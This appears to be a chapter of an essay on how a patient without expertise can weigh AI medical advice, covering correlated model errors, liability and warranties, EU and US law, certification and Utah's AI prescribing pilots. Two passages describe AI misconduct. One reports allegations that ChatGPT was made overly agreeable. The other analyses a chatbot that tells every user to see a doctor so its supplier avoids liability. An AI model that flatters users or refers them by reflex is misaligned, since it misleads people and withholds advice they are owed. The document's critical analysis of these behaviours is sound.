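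The patient should therefore not choose a poor second advisor just because it is different. Suppose her first advisor is right 80% of the time. One candidate for the second opinion is right 70% of the time and fully independent. Another is right 90% of the time but errs in 40% of the cases where the first advisor does. If the second advisor agrees with the first, she should be 90% confident in their answer with the independent candidate and 91% with the more accurate one. If they disagree, the more accurate candidate is much more useful, because following it makes her right 86% of the time. With the independent one, her best option is to stay with her first advisor, which makes her right 63% of the time.

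### Four second opinions on a back operation

A patient whose chatbot has recommended the operation can most easily get a second opinion by asking the same model again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which students asked a model each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller model that had to reason step by step did better, but 28% of its consistent answers were still wrong. A changed answer therefore shows the patient that the model is uncertain, but a repeated answer is little evidence that it is right.

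Another company's model is a better choice. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. The table shows what those correlations would mean for the yes-or-no question above if they applied to it and each advisor were right 80% of the time.

| Second opinion | Share of the first advisor's errors it repeats | Chance that the shared answer is right |
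|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 84% | 82% |
| Another company's model | 54% | 87% |
| A surgeon who copies an AI half the time | 60% | 86% |
| A fully independent advisor | 20% | 94% |

A human surgeon has better access to the facts than either model. He can examine the patient and look at the images, while a chatbot may have only the written report and what she types. He therefore has a separate way to reach an answer, which is what Goldman recommends. People also seem to err more independently of one another than models do. By the same formula, human annotators in Kohli's figures were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Neither point shows how often a surgeon and a chatbot make the same mistakes. Models learn partly from what doctors write, so a mistaken belief common among doctors may appear in both. And if the surgeon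 earns a fee for each operation, he may agree with the chatbot's recommendation because of the fee rather than the condition of her back.

The surgeon may also have asked an AI himself. Suppose he copies the chatbot's answer half the time and otherwise uses his own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, he gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, because he copies it in half of cases and makes the same error himself in a fifth of the rest. This is the second row of the first table, so his agreement raises her confidence to 86%, compared with 94% if he had worked alone. A surgeon who forms his own view first and then tests the AI's reasons against the scan could be more accurate than either he or the AI would be alone.

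The patient needs to know which kind of surgeon she has, but the surgeon may not want to tell her. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned their courses with a simulated academic advisor. In some versions, an AI helped catch the advisor's mistake, and everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants trusted the advisor less after a mistake, but did not trust the AI any more for correcting it. A surgeon who expects the same reaction has a reason not to mention an AI's corrections.

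### Estimating independence without expertise

A novice can start by asking where each opinion came from. Two apps with different names may run on the same company's model, and two surgeons may have trained under the same professor. But advisors with no known connection can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

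She can also count how often the advisors disagree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Two independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of yes-or-no questions. If they disagree on only 16%, they may share errors, as in the worked example. They may also be more accurate than she thought, because two independent advisors who are each right 91% of the time also disagree on about 16% of questions. To tell these explanations apart, she needs to know how accurate the advisors are.

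If she has the correct answers, she can measure the overlap directly. If an advisor gets 20 of 100 test questions wrong, an independent advisor of the same quality should repeat about four of those errors. If the second repeats 12, it is clearly not independent. The estimate is rough, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. Errors on easy questions deserve the most attention, for the reason Kuai and colleagues give. When they gave less weight to AI checkers that shared errors with one another or with the model under review, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote. Few patients could run such a test, but a consumer organisation could publish the results for pairs of popular chatbots.

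Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The patient asks two AIs, in separate conversations, whether more than half of patients like her recover within a year without surgery. In new conversations, she asks both whether half or fewer do. Exactly one of these statements is true, so if both AIs accept both statements, both must have accepted the false one. In the experiments, with a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It cannot detect a shared mistake when both AIs accept the false statement and reject the true one.

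The way she asks can make the advisors less independent. If she tells the second what the first recommended, it may just agree. If she sounds keen on the operation, and both models tend to agree with their users, both may recommend it because of her wording. She can avoid these problems by starting a new conversation and describing her case neutrally. A mistake in the scan report is harder to guard against, because it can mislead every advisor who relies on the report, human or AI. She would need someone to look at the images again.

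## Making someone pay for bad advice

A patient who cannot judge advice may still be able to find out who pays if it is bad. Liability protected clients well in the 2011 experiment, where the software enforced it, but a real patient depends on contracts, courts and insurers.

Liability can compensate a patient for a bad outcome and deter suppliers from causing one. A supplier that voluntarily accepts liability can also signal that its advice is good. A fine that goes to the government deters suppliers without compensating the patient, while insurance that costs every supplier the same compensates the patient but gives suppliers no reason to take care.

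Deterrence depends on how many victims can win their cases. Suppose an extra check on each answer costs the supplier 2 per user and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury worth 50,000. The check prevents an average of 5 of harm per user, so it is worth making. If every victim could prove her claim, the check would save the supplier 5 per user in damages, and the supplier would make it. If only 30% can, the check saves 1.50, which is less than it costs, so the supplier does better by skipping it. The company pays these damages, not the AI, so liability improves the AI's advice only if the company changes how it trains or checks the model.

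### What a promise to pay reveals

A five-year warranty costs a maker of unreliable washing machines more than it costs a maker of good ones, so buyers can treat it as evidence of quality even if they know nothing about washing machines.

The same can work for advice. Suppose bad advice costs a client 1,000, and one advisor is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 20%. A client who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random loses 125 on average. Each advisor can promise to pay her 1,000 if the advice proves wrong, and charge an extra 100 for the promise. Keeping the promise costs the better advisor 50 per client on average and the worse one 200, so only the better one gains by making it.

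A promise to pay for bad advice works only if the advisor can pay, a court will enforce the promise, and the client can prove that the advice failed. The table shows the average cost of the promise per client.

| | Advisor who is wrong 5% of the time | Advisor who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Client can always prove failure and collects 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Client can prove 40% of failures and collects 1,000 | 20 | 80 |
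| Client can always prove failure but collects only 400 | 20 | 80 |
| Client can prove 40% of failures and collects 2,500 | 50 | 200 |

In the second and third rows, both advisors gain by making the promise for an extra 100, so the promise no longer shows the client which advisor is better. In the fourth row, the payment is raised to 1,000 / 0.4, so the promise distinguishes them again.

A promise to pay for bad advice can also be evidence of honesty, because an advisor that recommends something it believes to be wrong should expect to pay more often than one that reports its best judgement.

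### Bauer's model of the promise

Bauer puts this reasoning into a mathematical model of professional firms that use AI. A careful legal memorandum used to be some evidence of competence, because it was expensive for a weak firm to produce. Bauer argues that although AI now makes persuasive documents cheap for everyone, a firm can still show competence by promising to pay for failures. The promise is meant to show whether the firm has people who can step in when its AI goes wrong. Bauer assumed several of the model's parameters rather than estimating them. He also runs a compliance consultancy and is writing a book for practitioners on the subject.

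The model has four steps:

1. A failure costs the client *v*, and the client can prove it with probability *θ*. To compensate the client fully on average, the firm must promise at least *v*/*θ*.
2. A reviewer who uses no AI from the same source would establish a failure with probability *θ*₀. A share *κ* of failures come from mistakes that AI models have in common. If the reviewer relies on the firm's model to a degree *ξ*, between 0 and 1, the probability of proof falls to *θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*).
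3. The firm can promise at most *M* times the loss. *M* is the lower of two limits, what the firm can pay and what courts will enforce.
4. A promise that compensates the client fully is therefore possible only if *ξκ* ≤ 1 − 1/(*Mθ*₀).

Suppose the loss is 100,000, *θ*₀ is 0.85 and *M* is 2, so the firm can promise up to 200,000. With an independent reviewer, it has to promise 100,000 / 0.85, or about 118,000. If 60% of failures are shared and the reviewer relies half on the same model, *θ* falls to 0.595 and the firm has to promise about 168,000, which it can still do.

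Bauer expects individual mistakes to decline faster than shared ones as models improve, an assumption he bases on the measurements of correlated error described in the previous section. Failures would then become rarer but harder to prove. If nearly all remaining failures are shared, the limit on *ξ* is 1 − 1/(2 × 0.85), or 0.412. A reviewer who relies half on the same model exceeds this limit, because the firm would then have to promise about 235,000.

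Better records of what the AI did raise *θ*₀ but do not remove the shared blind spot. Even if *θ*₀ were 1, a reviewer who relied half on the same model would miss half of the shared failures. Bauer therefore proposes requiring reviewers to use a different model from the one they are checking. He excludes cases that a mechanical check can settle, such as whether a program compiles.

Bauer puts the limit set by courts in the United States at about the size of the loss, and in England at about three times the loss. If the limit equals the loss (*M* = 1), no firm could promise full compensation unless its clients could prove every failure.

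A promise can signal competence without meeting that condition. Suppose the client of the same two advisors can prove 85% of failures, but a court will enforce no more than 1,000. The promise costs the advisors 42.50 and 170, so if the client pays an extra 100 for advice that comes with it, only the better advisor gains by offering it. The client still loses a little on average when the advice fails, but she has learned which advisor is better. Bauer's condition assumes that clients won't pay extra for competence unless the promise covers their whole loss, but he accepts that a smaller promise keeps some of its value as a signal.

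### What the patient would have to prove

A probability of 0.85 is optimistic for a back operation. In the invented example from the first section, 60 in 100 patients recover with the operation and 50 in 100 without it. If an AI wrongly advises 100 such patients against surgery, 50 recover anyway. Of the 50 who remain in pain, 10 would have recovered with the operation.

Nobody can tell which ten. For each of the 50, there is a 20% chance that the advice caused the pain. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject all 50 claims, and the supplier would pay nothing for the ten injuries. If the court instead awarded each patient a fifth of the full damages, the supplier would pay the right total, but 40 patients would receive money for pain that the advice did not cause.

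Harm from bad medical advice is easier to prove when it involves a clear event than when it involves a condition like chronic back pain. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A doctor can tell a court what prompt treatment of that condition usually achieves.

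### European law from 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product, whether or not users pay for it. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new rules, according to the law firm blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Each EU country must also write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the start date.

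The directive would help the patient with evidence. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose what it knows about the model's faults. Three further rules bear on what she must prove:

- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. A 20% chance would hardly count as likely.
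- If she proves that the AI was defective and that her injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. The supplier can try to rebut this, for example with trial results like those above.
- The supplier escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

A later, better version of the model does not by itself make the old one defective, so she cannot win just by showing that the new version answers correctly.

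Compensation covers death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, along with the financial losses that follow from them. It does not cover money lost through bad advice alone, so someone whose bank's chatbot steered her into the worse index fund could not claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says this gap matters for AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its agent causes.

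It is also uncertain whether advice counts as part of the product. The directive's introductory text, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, treats AI providers as manufacturers but does not count information as a product. An older ruling suggests that this distinction could decide a case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper only its medium. The reader could still bring other claims, such as one based on the publisher's fault.

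A chatbot's supplier could likewise argue that its software merely delivers information. The patient could reply that the software made the mistake itself, whereas a newspaper prints a mistake made by a person. Her argument seems stronger when the AI has misread her scan report, but the ruling was made under the old directive and did not concern software, so courts will have to decide the question.

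A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it, and formally withdrew it in October 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Fault-based claims remain a matter for national law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation.

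### Lawsuits over chatbots' advice

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and played down its dangerous errors. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

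Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it, and of misleading consumers about its safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. One case in Iowa's petition involves a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI responds that it has added parental controls and other protections for young users. Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

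The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which requires them to show that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT. That is easier than proving that a particular answer caused an injury. A win would deter false claims about safety, but it would not necessarily compensate a patient who received wrong advice.

Individuals who sue in American courts also face the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. A victim's widow disputes another possible defence, that the constitutional right to free speech protects the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.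 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that families of people who died are testing in San Francisco whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

A Canadian tribunal answered a simpler version of the question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's written policy did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. He could prove the mistake easily because the correct rule was on the airline's website, whereas the patient has no such page to show a court.

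### Suppliers who cannot pay

Winning a case is worth little if the supplier has no money. Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets are worth less than the harm it may cause. Bauer cites Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis, in which liability is limited in practice to the assets a victim can reach. A company with 100,000 in assets has the same to lose from an injury that causes 100,000 in damage as from one that causes 10 million. It can also promise generous compensation that it will never pay, so the patient needs to know who guarantees the payment.

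When a professional firm gives bad advice, its insurer usually pays. According to Bauer, insurers could from January 2026 add standard clauses excluding liability for generative AI to general business policies. By spring, W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers and other large insurers had filed to adopt these clauses or wording of their own. An exclusion applies only if the insurer attaches it to a policy, so these filings do not show how many firms have lost cover.

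Bauer estimates the effect of full use of the exclusions on 24 combinations of service and country. The firm's ability to pay is the tighter limit on its promise in three of them with insurance and in eleven without it, assuming that a firm's own capital is 15% of its former cover. When he varies that share between 5% and 25%, the number without insurance ranges from ten to eighteen, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

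Some insurers, including Munich Re and insurers at Lloyd's of London, now sell dedicated cover for AI liability. Bauer, citing a 2026 study by Leung and colleagues, puts the available amount at roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk. That could easily cover one patient's injury, but if a flaw in one model injured 1,000 patients and each lost $100,000, the harm would total $100 million, and $25 million would cover only a quarter of it. Car insurers can count on most of their customers not crashing on the same day, but when an insurer's customers all use the same model, one flaw can lead to many claims at once.

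Insurance also affects what a patient can learn from an advisor's promise. If a good and a bad advisor pay the same premium, the promise costs them the same, and the patient can no longer use it to tell them apart. An insurer that investigates its customers will charge the worse advisor more, which restores the difference in cost. The patient then benefits from the knowledge of an insurer that has its own money at stake.

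The European directive gives her another way to reach someone who can pay. If a small company sells an app built on a defective model, the company and the model's developer may each be liable for her whole loss. If nobody liable can pay, EU countries may set up a scheme to compensate her, but they don't have to.

### Disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a warning that they make mistakes and that users should not rely on them for medical decisions. Such a disclaimer is the opposite of a warranty, and it would help a patient choose between chatbots if only the suppliers of unreliable ones used it. When every supplier uses much the same wording, she cannot tell from it which chatbot is least reliable. She would learn more if one supplier dropped the disclaimer for a particular kind of question and accepted liability for the answers.

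Under the new European rules, a supplier cannot use a contract to limit what it owes a person injured by a defective product. A warning may still weaken her case. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its labelling and instructions when deciding this. They can also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, and the supplier might argue that she was because she ignored a clear warning. This argument is weaker if the supplier advertises its chatbot as a source of health advice, because courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product.

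### Losses too small to sue over

Some bad advice harms many people slightly. Suppose a bank's chatbot steers a million customers into a fund that costs each $20 more than an equivalent one. Together they lose $20 million, but most would never notice the loss, and few would sue over $20. The threat of individual lawsuits therefore gives the bank almost no reason to stop.

A public authority can handle such cases better because it can investigate the chatbot once for everyone. At the maximum penalty Florida seeks from OpenAI, 2,000 proven violations would cost a company the same $20 million. The authority need not find a customer who knows she received bad advice, because it can compare the chatbot's recommendations with the funds' fees. Checking advice about back operations is harder because the authority would need medical experts to say which answers were wrong.

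### When every answer is "see a doctor"

A supplier can also reduce its liability by making its AI too cautious. Suppose a user describes a symptom that turns out to be serious in 1 case in 100,000, and missing a serious case does 500,000 of harm. Waiting then causes an average harm of 5 per user, while a visit to the doctor costs each user 50 in time and fees. Most users would do better to wait. But a liable supplier expects to pay up to 5 per user if its AI tells users to wait, and nothing if the AI sends them all to a doctor.

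In the economists' model, liability did not have this effect, because the seller who recommended the big treatment also had to provide it at her own cost. An AI recommends scans and visits that somebody else provides and the patient or her insurer pays for. Liability therefore still discourages undertreatment, but the cost of providing treatment no longer discourages overtreatment. Some doctors order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, a practice called defensive medicine, and an AI could do the same for millions of people at once.

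Such advice is also a failure of honesty. If the AI thinks the symptom is almost certainly harmless, it should say so and state the small risk, rather than only tell the user to see a doctor. A user who gets the same warning about every symptom cannot tell which ones are urgent.

In principle, the law could make suppliers pay for needless treatment too. But few patients would find out they had a claim, and an AI that refuses to answer leaves them with no advice to complain about. Courts are more likely to hear about an illness that an AI missed than about the thousands of unnecessary visits it caused.

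## Certifying an AI advisor

Certification is a third party's statement that an advisor has met a standard, as when a state licenses a surgeon. It is meant to protect the patient before something goes wrong, whereas liability applies only afterward, and she may be unable to prove that anything did go wrong. Although she cannot judge how well an AI reads scan reports, she can find out whether someone able to judge has approved it.

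Such assessors are the "meta-experts" on Goldman's list, and he treats the degrees and licences they award as a form of agreement. Examiners certify a trainee who has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. If they are mistaken about what an operation relieves, they will pass candidates who repeat the mistake and may fail an AI that has it right.

### Who assesses the assessor

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. A patient who relies on a certifier has the same problem with the certifier, because she has to know whether it can test medical advice and whether it reports what it finds. If another body accredits the certifier, she has to judge that body too. Goldman distinguishes real experts from reputational ones, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. If the patient can't check anything in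 the chain of certificates, it shows only that the advisor has a good reputation.

American judges have a similar problem when they decide which scientific testimony a jury may hear. From 1923 to 1993, the main test was whether the expert's method had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then made this one of four criteria. Another, peer review, also relies on the opinion of other experts. A judge who asks about general acceptance still has to decide whose acceptance counts, because the practitioners of a field may accept an unsound method, as astrologers generally accept astrology.

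The patient can stop the regress before she is certain that the certifier deserves her trust, because a certificate from a certifier she only partly trusts can still be useful evidence. Suppose half of all medical chatbots give good advice. A strict certifier passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so its certificate raises the probability that a chatbot is good from 50% to 82%. A lax certifier passes 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, so its certificate raises the probability only to 54%. If the patient thinks there is a 70% chance that the certifier is strict and a 30% chance that it is lax, a certificate raises the probability that the chatbot is good to 71%.

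A non-expert can learn more about a certifier if someone tests it on cases with known answers. A consumer organisation could submit 20 medical chatbots, ten of them deliberately altered to give dangerous advice, and publish how many of those ten the certifier passed. Doctors would have to help prepare the altered chatbots, but anyone could read the result. Like the insurers described in the previous section, a certifier also has a reason to be strict if it must pay when an advisor it certified causes harm.

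### When the certified pay the certifier

Certifiers usually charge the businesses they assess. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that such a certifier may tell buyers almost nothing, even if it never lies.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly at no cost. It sets a pass mark and charges a fee for the certificate.

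| Pass mark | Average quality of those who pass | Average quality of the rest | Highest fee | Share who pay | Certifier's income per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 0 | 50 | – | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The certificate raises a seller's price by 50 whatever the pass mark is, so the certifier earns most by passing everyone. Buyers then learn nothing from a certificate. Sellers still pay, because buyers would assume that a seller without a certificate was the worst on the market.

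Lizzeri's result depends on having only one certifier. He also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. Competition did not have that effect on credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the large rating agencies have mostly charged the borrowers, who can approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of the original ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Investors who had only the ratings couldn't tell how much error or leniency had gone into them.

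Changing who chooses and pays an assessor can make assessments more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories continued to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Others were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and researchers rechecked some of the readings. The second group of auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI supplier could likewise pay into a common fund that assigns its assessor.

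The EU's AI Act will require risk management and an assessment before sale, among other duties, for "high-risk" AI systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For many of the other systems, the supplier may carry out the assessment itself.

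### What passing an exam shows

A medical exam contains a few hundred of the many thousands of questions it could include. A good score is evidence about the rest because of how people learn. Someone who can work out the right drug for an unfamiliar case has usually studied for years, and in that time she also learned things the exam did not cover. The exam is also not the only evidence of competence, since a doctor has treated patients under supervision and a lawyer who passed the bar exam has usually spent years at law school.

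A language model can reach the same score in other ways. Its training data may include the questions or close copies of them. It may also be excellent at written cases but poor at skills such as noticing that a patient has left out an important symptom. Examiners never had to test such skills separately because human candidates who could pass the rest of the exam already had them.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some talked to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

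When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some participants left out details that the model needed, and others did not follow its correct suggestions. Exam questions don't reveal either problem, because they supply every relevant fact and the candidate's answer is final. Tests with simulated patients didn't reveal them either. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A certifier could find out by requiring a test with lay users, since a high exam score would not show it.

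### A licence in stages

A state can also let an AI treat real patients under supervision, and loosen that supervision if the AI performs well. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 with an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, upload photos of their face and answer health questions, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

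The app can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Supervision has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. The state's rules call for two independent physicians.
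2. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. Some accounts count the first 100 patients as part of the 500.
3. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the samples as weekly, while the state's own page calls for monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

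A pilot can move past the first stage only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The company says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

The more prescriptions physicians check, the more likely these reviews are to detect a fault. Suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week in the last stage, and physicians check 20 of them each week for 40 weeks. The table gives their chance of finding at least one faulty prescription, assuming they recognise every fault they see.

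| Share of prescriptions that are faulty | First 100 patients | 500 patients | One week's sample of 20 | 40 weeks of samples (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% | 55% |

By the earlier reasoning about sample sizes, 100 patients without a fault would show only that the fault rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would show that it is probably below 0.6%. If the rate were 0.1%, the app would issue about eight faulty prescriptions in the 40 weeks, and physicians would check perhaps one of them.

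Samples are also slow to reveal a change. Suppose an update raises the share of faulty prescriptions from 1% to 5%, and the state investigates whenever physicians find three or more faults in four weeks. This rule would catch the change within a month 77% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in any month without a change. By then about 40 patients would have had a faulty prescription. The state also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription.

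The 95% requirement is a weak filter if it covers only the first 100 patients, because an AI whose true rate of agreement is 93% would still pass 29% of the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has stricter requirements for a related pilot for psychiatric refills, run by Legion. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. An AI with a true rate of 98% would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the second requirement.

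### What the physicians' agreement measures

The result also depends on how the state counts agreement. An older pilot uses a system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

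The AI would fail a 95% requirement like the acne pilot's on the first figure and pass on the second. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had not agreed, so this review could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also send the second physician some renewals the first had approved. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has started an independent one.

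Agreement with physicians measures the AI's competence only to the extent that the physicians are right. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, which would make the AI look better than it is. The state could measure how often this happens by mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the physicians approve. Agreement also doesn't show that patients are better off. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the Doctronic pilot but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

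Acne is a good subject for a pilot because patients can see whether the cream is working. They also answer weekly follow-up questions, which will usually reveal a failed treatment. The state says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is sensible, but it means staged licences will come last for decisions like whether to have a back operation, where patients most need someone else's judgement.

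### Who speaks for the state

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said of the Doctronic pilot that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Utah denies this. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla says that the state neither endorses nor approves the company's use of AI, and forbids advertising that implies otherwise. The state has only agreed to waive some of its rules for a year. Every prescription has a physician's name on it, and the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

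A patient could easily mistake permission to run a trial for a certificate of quality. She can conclude from the pilot that the state has published the conditions, that physicians review some of the prescriptions, and that she can ask to speak to a physician at any hour.

Utah's experience also shows the regress in practice. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot. It asked the state to suspend the pilot and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" come before safety. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had no interest in any company's finances. Two public bodies therefore disagreed about whether the assessment was sound, and a novice had no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

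She could take both sides' interests into account. The AI office's official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and physicians may lose work to an AI that prescribes. Their dispute improved the checks. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals, and Utah says outside evaluators will examine future ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, still objects that these pilots replace constant human review with occasional review.

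### Assessors inside the company

An outside examiner sees only a model's answers. In late 2026, two AI companies began letting assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six of METR's staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had based an earlier review on documents, written answers and interviews. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

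METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

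The patient couldn't have followed the redacted evidence herself, but the redactions still affect her because they hide it from outside experts who might have told her that METR was wrong. METR limits this harm by saying when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. If METR had no right to say so, readers couldn't tell a complete report from one missing its main findings.

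METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. An assessor's agreement is more credible when it is also willing to publish disagreements like this one.

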